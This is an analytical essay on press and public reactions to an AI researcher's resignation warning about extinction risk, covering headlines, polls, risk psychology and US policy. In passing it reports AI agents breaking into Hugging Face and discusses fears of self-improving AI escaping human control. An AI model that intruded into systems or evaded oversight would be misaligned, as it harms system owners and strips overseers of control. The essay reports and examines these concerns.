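On the evening of September 8, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread of seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. In the first post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In the third, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The technology blogger paddo (2026) notes in *I Agree With Jacob* that the sixth post suggested a solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

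Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the third post within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, or making it act as people intend.

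Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced these posts two days later with their view counts. Hubinger's reply, which put a number on the claim, had 40.2 million views, compared with 24.1 million for Coxon's third post, which it answered. Coxon's opening post had already passed 115 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). The third post therefore had at most about a fifth as many views as the first, and the suggestion of a temporary ban came three posts later.

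This may help explain why the Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon had failed to answer "the most essential question", what people should do about it. He had offered an answer to governments and companies, but not much of one to ordinary readers. Coxon was already dropping qualifications in his thread before any journalist shortened it.

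News coverage also reported views as people. The summary published with Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the posts as "seen by 100 million people". X counts views, and one person who scrolls past a post three times can add three. Later polls are a better guide to how many people had absorbed the warning.

### Why this warning spread

Other safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's opening post had 169 million views by September 13. Lichtenberg (2026) asked a good question in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, since Coxon was repeating what people in the field had said for years.

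One explanation, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, is that "fear sells" because it is a simple story that people cannot ignore. But earlier warnings were frightening too, so something else must have changed by September. Interconnects adds that the post landed in a very different environment. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which made loss of control easier to imagine.

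paddo thinks the decisive difference was that colleagues still at the companies agreed in public. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". This explanation fits the order of events and the size of Hubinger's audience. But the post had other advantages, including help from the press. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Coxon, or someone helping him, had evidently told people in advance. That is normal for anyone with an announcement to make, and it does not explain why Hubinger and the others agreed with him.

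### The posts and the headlines

The headlines changed some things, but the most alarming words in the coverage came from the posts themselves. Coxon wrote "gambling with our lives" and Hubinger wrote "kill all humans." Sumner and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in health news. This makes it hard to argue that journalists invented the panic.

*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), published by the San Francisco site SFist, dropped "more than" from Hubinger's estimate, which made him sound less worried than he was. The article's summary also added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that was not in his reply, but it kept his view that current risks are low. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept "more than".

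PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) did the same, and put the whole phrase in quotation marks although Hubinger had not written it as one sentence. Both headlines are faithful to his wording but slightly muddled, because a 10% chance that AI *could* kill everyone literally means a small chance that extinction is possible. He almost certainly meant a more than 10% chance that it *will*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was the clearest, reporting that he put the odds of extinction within the decade at over 10%.

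The dates also ran together. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which means about 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) began by reporting that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade", although Hubinger's figure covered a period more than twice as long. If his risk were exactly 10% and the same every year, the chance by the end of 2030 would be a little over 4%. (He did not say that it was the same every year, and someone who expects AI to improve very quickly might put more of the risk later or earlier.)

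TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) went furthest. Coxon had reported what his colleagues feared might happen, and he had not mentioned robots. By using the word "reveals," the celebrity news site presented a fear as inside information about a date. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro objects to this change in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), arguing that a date needs its own evidence. Predicting dangerous capabilities by 2030 is different from predicting that somebody will deploy them by then, that they will defeat every safeguard, and that they will kill everyone.

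The same Associated Press story shows how much depends on who writes the headline. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) opened with text from that story under a calm and accurate title. Fortune told readers that Coxon had quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". He had spent those three years at two companies, mostly at OpenAI. The blogger paddo says he was at Anthropic for four months but also dates his arrival to July, which would make it about two. Fortune's mistake made a newcomer to Anthropic look like a veteran, though he had still seen three years of frontier research.

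Commentary moved further from the posts. Newport quotes Hubinger's reply under the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Attributing the fear to Anthropic has some basis, because Hubinger had written "we" about the belief and "I personally" about the number. But calling it a threat implies that Anthropic would kill people on purpose. Newport may have meant that a company which believes this and keeps building is behaving as badly as one that makes threats. That argument is worth discussing, but the title doesn't make it.

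Two omissions mattered more than any of these changes. Hubinger wrote on X that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about AI building smarter versions of itself, which was "happening faster than we thought". The British radio station Gaydio and the Bahraini news site GDN Online both reported the first remark near the top of their stories. But it was not in the reply that had been viewed 40 million times, or in any of the headlines about his estimate. Those headlines also left out self-improvement, although Coxon had mentioned it in his first post and told CNN the next day that it frightened him more than anything current models can do.

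A researcher's warning that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is much harder to assess when news coverage omits that he considers today's models low-risk and fears what they may soon help to build. A reader who sees only the warning may look at the chatbot on her phone, which cannot reliably book a restaurant, and conclude that the researcher is mad or selling something. If she sees the full claim, she can recognize that the chatbot's failures don't settle the matter and ask how far AI has taken over the work of AI research, a question with evidence on both sides.

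### The turn to who profits

The warning drew suspicion almost as quickly as alarm. Coxon had tried to prevent that suspicion by writing that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". By the evening of September 9, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, was telling a doubter on X that he and his colleagues were simply scared, and that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

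That day, Axios reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a public relations blunder or "a calculated dose of fear marketing" ahead of a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Both are judgements about communication, not about whether he was right. Axios also noted that others had given similar figures for years. Geoffrey Hinton had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk at up to 20%. It also listed Dario Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome that might include disasters most people would survive.

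Coxon answered the question about his own interests in an interview with Axios the same day. He said he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This is a good answer about his own motives, but readers can learn little from it about the company's.

Over the next two weeks, columnists focused on those motives. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued on September 14 that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Ball has a fair point about incentives, but the claim about predictions fits poorly with Benjamin Todd's comparison of recent forecasts, though Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, not about extinction. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10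 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, described apocalyptic ideas as part of a "viciously recursive AI hype cycle" that serves the industry's need for capital.

In the first days, many readers heard about the danger but not about the capability that was supposed to cause it. In the next two weeks, they heard that talk of danger is a way to advertise capability, often without learning whether the capability exists. Neither kind of story gives readers enough information to work out how likely the harm is.

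### Did nobody examine the claims?

Karl Bode, a technology journalist, thinks the press failed completely. Bode (2026) writes in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that reporters repeated doomsday talk for which Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence", and that the *New York Times* treated a man who had spent four months at Anthropic as a heroic rebel. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign critical of AI, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) similarly accuses journalists of parroting round numbers and seldom asking where they come from. Linehan (2026) complains more mildly in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

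Some of the coverage did examine the claim. On September 9, the morning after the resignation, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, separated what Coxon had said from what people thought he had said. She explained that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. She also stressed that Hubinger's figure was personal. That day, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad ways the harm could come about: people using AI to make weapons and people losing control of it. GDN Online noted that Hubinger had not spelled out how AI might wipe people out.

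Axios also explained that researchers may use "10%" as shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside the companies hear it as a safety rating. Its reporters asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the shock well but is less useful for understanding the evidence, because Hubinger's figure could not come from tests and accident records, as Boeing's would.

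The critics have a stronger case about that evidence. Reporters examined what Coxon meant, what he stood to gain and what kinds of disaster he might have in mind, but much less often why anyone should believe 10% rather than 1% or 50%. According to ifeng Tech's summary of a TechCrunch discussion, the editor Anthony Ha pointed out that the figure came with no calculation that others could check. A reporter could have followed up by asking Hubinger to break the estimate into steps.

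Suppose Hubinger had answered that superintelligence within ten years was 50% likely, that people would then have a 40% chance of losing control of it, and that losing control would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. Multiplying the three gives 10%. These numbers are invented, but an answer like this would let a reader disagree with one step and keep the others. A reader who put the chance of losing control at 10% would get 2.5% overall. Davila Montenegro warns that multiplying guesses can mislead when the uncertainties are linked, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. He also wants forecasters to say which observations would change their minds, which Hubinger could have done without statistics.

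The critics made the kind of mistakes they complained about. Bode writes that the press told people software had "gained human-level awareness", and that Coxon's main fear is that it has "gone sentient". Coxon's warning was about systems that improve themselves and acquire power, which would be dangerous whether or not they were aware of anything. Bode seems to have turned a claim about ability into one about inner life, the subject of the debate that Anthis and colleagues call "mind", and then refuted that claim instead. He also writes that Coxon spoke up after making "a small fortune". Coxon may have earned a great deal at OpenAI, but Bode gives no figure, and the Anthropic shares never vested.

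Jones mocks journalists for how they handled the number, but he also reduces "more than 10%" to 10%. He writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement. If he means a system that redesigns itself without human help, he is right that nobody has shown one. But AI already does a growing share of the work of building its successors, as METR found at Anthropic. A report on how much further that could go would have served readers better than repeating the 10% figure or flatly denying recursive self-improvement.

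A few prominent stories can disprove the claim that nobody examined the warnings, but they can't show what the typical reader saw. Finding that out would require taking a random sample of September's articles and checking each one for Hubinger's word "low", his reason for worry and any question about his evidence. The headlines suggest that many people saw the number without any of these.

### One believer, one sceptic

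Zeteo, the news outlet founded by Mehdi Hasan, responded to the uproar by publishing two essays on consecutive days. In his introduction, Hasan asked whether readers should be worried or the warnings were overblown, and promised an essay "from each side". In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) restated the case from his book and called everyone's death the most likely outcome. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) compared the idea to the plot of a science fiction film and advised caution about the industry's warnings.

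The format has some merit because each writer could make his case at length without interruption, and readers learned that informed people disagree. But only paying subscribers could read the full essays. Everyone else got the titles, Hasan's note and a few opening paragraphs, which left many people with only a plan to save humanity and an accusation of greed.

The pair also left out the estimate that had started the argument. Soares describes "at least a 10% chance" as a "slightly weaker version" of his own view, but the difference is large. Someone who puts extinction at 10% is alarmed but expects to live, unlike someone who thinks it is the most likely outcome. The two may well want different policies, since a slower pace with good testing could look sensible at 10% and hopeless at 90%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could put him close to either of them, but he had not gone as far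 as Soares, and he plainly disagreed with Marx.

The two essays combined several separate questions into one, including whether the models are as capable as insiders claim, whether catastrophe is a serious risk, and whether the companies profit from saying so. Those three questions alone allow eight combinations of yes-or-no answers, and two essays can represent only two of them. Someone who answers yes to all three, believing that the danger is real and that Anthropic also benefits from talking about it, would find half of her opinion in each essay and would have to give up the other half to join a side. So would a reader who expects AI to help criminals break into hospitals but not to escape human control, or one who accepts the danger but thinks it is 50 years away.

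Zeteo had already published someone in the middle. Its earlier list of nine experts included Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, who had written that he did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction". He thought AI could go badly in a number of ways and that, at the current "frankly terrifying" pace, humanity would be lucky to avoid them all. Zeteo's headline said that all nine experts warned AI "could kill us all very soon", although Wolfe's post directly below it expressed uncertainty about extinction. An essay from him would have been harder to assign to a side.

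## What the public believes and whom it trusts

Zeteo's readers had to choose between an essay by a believer and one by a sceptic. Research on risky technologies suggests that many people simplify such questions without being prompted, judging both how useful and how dangerous a technology is by their overall feeling about it.

### Why people treat risk and benefit as opposites

In the real world, risk and benefit tend to go together. Societies put up with dangerous things that are useful, such as cars, and often ban dangerous things that are not. But in studies, people usually rate the technologies they consider more beneficial as less risky. They rate vaccines and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and food additives as the opposite. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked a technology tended to think its benefits were large and its risks small, while people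 who disliked it tended to think the reverse.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people use this feeling ("affect" in psychology) as a shortcut because it is easier than weighing risks and benefits separately. If so, people with little time to think should rely on it more. The researchers asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 items, including bicycles, cigarettes and nuclear power plants, once for risk and once for benefit. One group had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the other had unlimited time.

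For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two ratings across the students. A correlation of −1 means that one rating falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other; for alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the figure for any single item is unreliable, but the correlation was more negative in the hurried group for 19 of the 23 items.

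In a second experiment, Finucane and her colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits, and checked whether their rating of the other changed. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One text explained that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running a refrigerator.

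| What the text stressed | Predicted change in the other rating | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit falls | Yes |
| Low risk | Benefit rises | Yes |
| High benefit | Risk falls | Yes |
| Low benefit | Risk rises | No |

The replication largely confirmed the original result, except that people who read that a technology was of little use did not think it more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the change. A reader might instead reason that if nuclear power is useful, engineers must have worked hard to make it safe.

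### Capability is not the same as benefit

The finding comes from power stations and preservatives, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. If it does extend to AI, someone who reads that AI may cure most diseases will tend to think it safer than before, and someone who reads that it may kill everyone will tend to doubt that it will cure diseases. That would help explain why some people hear only the promises and others only the threats.

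The affect heuristic also covers only part of the claim that a model is both capable and dangerous. A capability can be good or bad news depending on who hears about it. Maintainers who had Claude Mythos's help welcomed its skill at writing exploits, but that skill was bad news for hospitals with old software. Disliking something doesn't make people think it is weak, since few people who hate nuclear weapons doubt their power. The heuristic therefore doesn't explain why some critics of the AI industry believe the models can't do what their makers say.

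The public can also be hopeful and worried about AI at once. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll in mid-September, found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The national totals show that both views were widespread, but not how many individuals held both.

### What frightening headlines do

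Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test of what AI warnings do to readers. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online experiments on the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

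The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. One group read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. In the third, they answered all three questions.

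The headlines about existential risk raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The average would change by about as much if one reader in four moved up a point and the rest didn't move.

If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, and one rating did. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. The adjustment matters because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at a 5% threshold three or four of these would look true by chance even if all were false. In the third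 and largest experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from no change. In the first, the existential headlines made people rate AI's capacity for immediate harm 0.18 points higher.

Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

In the third experiment, people thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of both about the same. This is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would also eliminate every job. Perhaps people don't imagine the consequences of something they consider far-fetched, or perhaps a scale that stops at 10 can't capture the difference. Either way, Price's argument that a huge loss makes even a small probability matter may not persuade readers who rate both losses the same.

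Participants in the experiments read five headlines, which takes a minute or two and is a poor model of months of news. They came from an online panel, and although the researchers balanced them by gender and ideology, they were not a random sample of the public. The researchers varied the kind of outcome but not the speaker, so the experiments don't show whether a warning is less convincing when it comes from a company that sells the model.

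### What people learn from using a chatbot

People who use a chatbot every day have their own evidence about AI, and some of it is hard to reconcile with the warnings. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

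The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to about 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Even at 97% accuracy, a user has plenty of failures to notice. If she asks ten such questions a day, each with an independent 3% chance of a wrong answer, she will see at least one mistake on about one day in four, and about nine mistakes a month.

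Those mistakes don't show that a model is harmless, because AI models don't follow the usual human order of mastering easy skills before hard ones. It is natural to conclude otherwise, since nobody would expect a man who could not count coffee mugs to break into a bank's computers. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has helped with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, while leading models still fail at tasks like counting the mugs.

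How the researchers chose their questions helps explain why such blunders become well known. They started with widely shared social media posts of models making elementary errors, then wrote new questions and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be simple and relatable, and a failure had to look absurd. The test therefore exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, but it is a good guide to the failures people post online, since people rarely post correct answers to such questions.

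Surveys give little sign that daily users are calmer about AI than other people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI in August, as were half of all Americans. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that more people were using chatbots while views of AI tilted negative, even among younger adults. In May, CBS News (2026) suggested that young people were less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs because they knew the technology better. But in a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor, nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

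These surveys do not settle the matter, because worry about AI can mean many things. A translator who has watched a chatbot do her work may worry about her income and still find talk of extinction silly. Surveys would be more informative if they asked users what they think the best models can do now and what they expect later.

Anthropic asked questions of that kind in August 2026 and published the answers in October as *The AI expectations gap*. Its employees and the American public largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Anthropic's employees presumably joined partly because they expected a lot from AI. Even so, the comparison suggests that the public understands present AI fairly well but expects much less rapid change. This matters for a warning like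 Evan Hubinger's because he considers today's models low-risk but fears their successors, and using a current chatbot provides very little evidence about what its successor will do in 2030.

### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on September 30, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The pollsters asked people how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The 73% in the headline combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

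The 73% can include people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say that she is somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. Some of the 25% may have weighed the evidence and found it weak, so not all of them were being dismissive.

In the same poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none. 86% supported requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

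The first two figures together show that at least 47% of Americans take the danger seriously without trusting the executives who warn about it, so distrust of the companies doesn't always lead people to dismiss the danger. Out of 100 people, 73 are concerned about human survival, and 26 did not express distrust of the companies' leaders. Even if all 26 are among the concerned, the other 47 concerned people distrust the leaders.

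September's news was mostly about losing control of AI, but when the pollsters asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents, 52% chose humans and 33% chose the agents.

People's answers about the pace of AI development vary a lot depending on the question. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) had covered a similar question from *The Economist* and YouGov in May. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, released an earlier survey.

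| Poll | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds in favour |
| *Economist*/YouGov, reported by Tech Newsday, May 2026 | The pace of AI development | 71% said too fast |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% said too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 30, 2026 | Which of four courses US companies should take | 30% said stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% said slow down |

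Support for stopping looks twice as high in the first poll as in the last, but this may reflect the options offered rather than a change of opinion. Someone who would most like companies to slow down may accept a pause if the only alternative is to carry on as before, but choose slowing down when that is an option. A campaigner could therefore cite one poll to claim that most Americans want a pause, and a company could cite another to claim that most do not. The CBS poll supports the more moderate reading, since it found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

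The polls used different samples and different wording, so we can't conclude from the 71% in May and the 64% in September that the warnings had calmed people down.

### Before and after the September warnings

Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, so its results can be compared fairly over time. In March 2026, 55% expected more harm, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53%. The most widely seen AI warnings in years apparently had little effect on this result.

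The warnings may still have had an effect. A person who starts to fear extinction within ten years may still expect AI to help with her emails next week. Other news could also have made some people more hopeful while the warnings made others more afraid. To measure the effect on fear of extinction, a pollster would need to ask the survival question just before and just after September 8, preferably of the same people.

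Unease about AI, often over jobs, had been growing well before Coxon resigned and the September warnings appeared. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. In Bentley and Gallup's polling, the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

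Fear that AI will end humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast, by 76% to 54%, according to AP-NORC.

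This is a recent reversal. In late 2024, Rutgers found Democrats *more* confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. Donald Trump then returned to office, and he and David Sacks attacked the warnings while supporting the industry. That may explain the reversal, because people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they like, or from opposing those they dislike. But conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, so if the attacks affected them, they kept their worry from growing but did not reduce it. Concern has also grown in Britain, where neither man holds office, as YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* shows. The dates alone can't separate the influence of American politics from that of better models, lost jobs and everything else that happened in those three years.

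### Whom people would rather believe

When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024.

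People who distrust AI companies seem more likely to want rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, from slowing development to banning some systems. People who trusted the government, or who saw larger risks, were more inclined to support them. The survey cannot show which of these attitudes comes first, but it is evidence against the idea that people who distrust the companies mostly lose interest.

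Many people don't trust the politicians who would write the rules either. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The rest mostly trusted Democrats more (23%), Republicans more (21%) or both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

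Ortutay and Sanders's interviews help explain how people can worry about AI without trusting those who warn about it. A truck driver in Minnesota said his main fear was losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. When discussing AI escaping human control, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His worries come from his job and a film, so it would make little difference to him if Anthropic turned out to be exaggerating. For people like him, a company's warning may publicize a fear they already had, and proof that the company was insincere might not remove it.

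Some people are also relaxed about AI for reasons unrelated to hype. A 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico thought AI was wonderful for some purposes but might make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections. The speed of its development did not bother her. Asking her whether she believes the warnings would reveal little of what she thinks.

### Do repeated warnings wear out belief?

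GPT-2 and Claude Mythos each gave the public a reason to suspect that AI companies raise false alarms. Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms will lead people to ignore later warnings, and unlike AI researchers, they have thousands of past warnings to study.

About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado appears in the warned area while the warning is in effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in places that had recently had more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate (roughly, the difference between an average place and one with distinctly more false alarms) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14%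 to 32% more injuries.

Surveys of how people respond to warnings have less consistent results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that neither the county's false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter.

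Both teams found that people had little idea of the actual false-alarm rate where they lived. In the southeastern survey, people thought the warnings were more accurate than they are, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to shelter. People's accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable than records of deaths, so the casualty figures deserve more weight. They suggest that false alarms do some damage, but that people don't stop believing warnings altogether, as the villagers do in the fable.

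It often makes sense to obey a warning that is usually wrong. Half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience compared with being caught in a tornado, so a one-in-four chance that the warning is right is ample reason to go. Some people who warn about AI also ask for something easy, such as installing an update. Pausing frontier development for a year is a much bigger step, and people may reasonably tolerate fewer false alarms from those who call for it.

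Tornado warnings also expire within about an hour, and then everybody knows whether there was a tornado. AI warnings are seldom settled so clearly. People still disagree about whether the warning about Mythos was a false alarm, and many remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", though its announcement never said that. The public may therefore blame the companies for some false alarms that they never raised.

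National polls show no sign so far that the public is tiring of warnings about AI. Over a year and a half in which the warnings became more frequent and more extreme, worry about AI grew, while trust in businesses' use of AI fell by four points. That is what one would expect if people were losing trust in those giving the warnings but were still afraid of AI, though a poll cannot show whether the people who remember GPT-2 are the ones who dismissed the warnings about Mythos.

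Stating a probability may help preserve trust. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reports an experiment in which people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer gave them advice, which sometimes included false alarms. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice. They followed it more and made better decisions when the forecast included the chance of freezing.

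Hubinger also gave a probability, but readers cannot learn from experience how far to trust it. The people salting roads saw forecasts for many nights and could notice whether it froze about as often as predicted. Hubinger's estimate covers a single decade. If the true chance of extinction is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity survives, and most people would then probably remember his warning as a false alarm.

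## How the double claim has shaped policy

Governments have to decide who may use each new model without waiting ten years to find out whether an estimate like Evan Hubinger's was right. Officials who agree that frontier models are both powerful and dangerous can still disagree about what to do. Suppose two senators are told that an American model can break into hospital computers and that Chinese companies will have an equally good one in six months, and both believe it. One may want to keep the model from the public until hospitals have repaired their software, while the other may want American companies to build the next model sooner so that the country keeps its lead.

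The senators disagree about where the danger lies. Staying ahead is a form of protection if the danger lies in who holds the model, but if it lies in the model itself, as it would with loss of control, a faster race brings it closer whoever wins. How much of its lead the country loses depends on what the government delays. A company that has to wait a month before selling a finished model can meanwhile use it to help build the next one, so the country loses little. It would lose much more from a pause in training. So even if competition with China is a strong argument against a long pause, it may be a weak one against a short test before release.

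A decision can follow a warning without being caused by it, so timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence comes from officials who explain why they acted, people who took part in the negotiations, and orders whose terms match what a company had claimed.

### An order about hacking

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which states that advanced AI capabilities "make our Nation stronger, but also introduce new national security considerations". He told agencies to strengthen the government's computers and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. He also wanted a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the operators of important systems could coordinate the search for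 software flaws, so that the skill that made the models dangerous would also be used for defense.

The most disputed part of the order concerns new models. The National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the models with other trusted partners, chosen jointly with the government. Under one clause, none of this authorises a compulsory licence. The test covers only hacking, whereas President Biden's 2023 order also listed evading human control as a danger.

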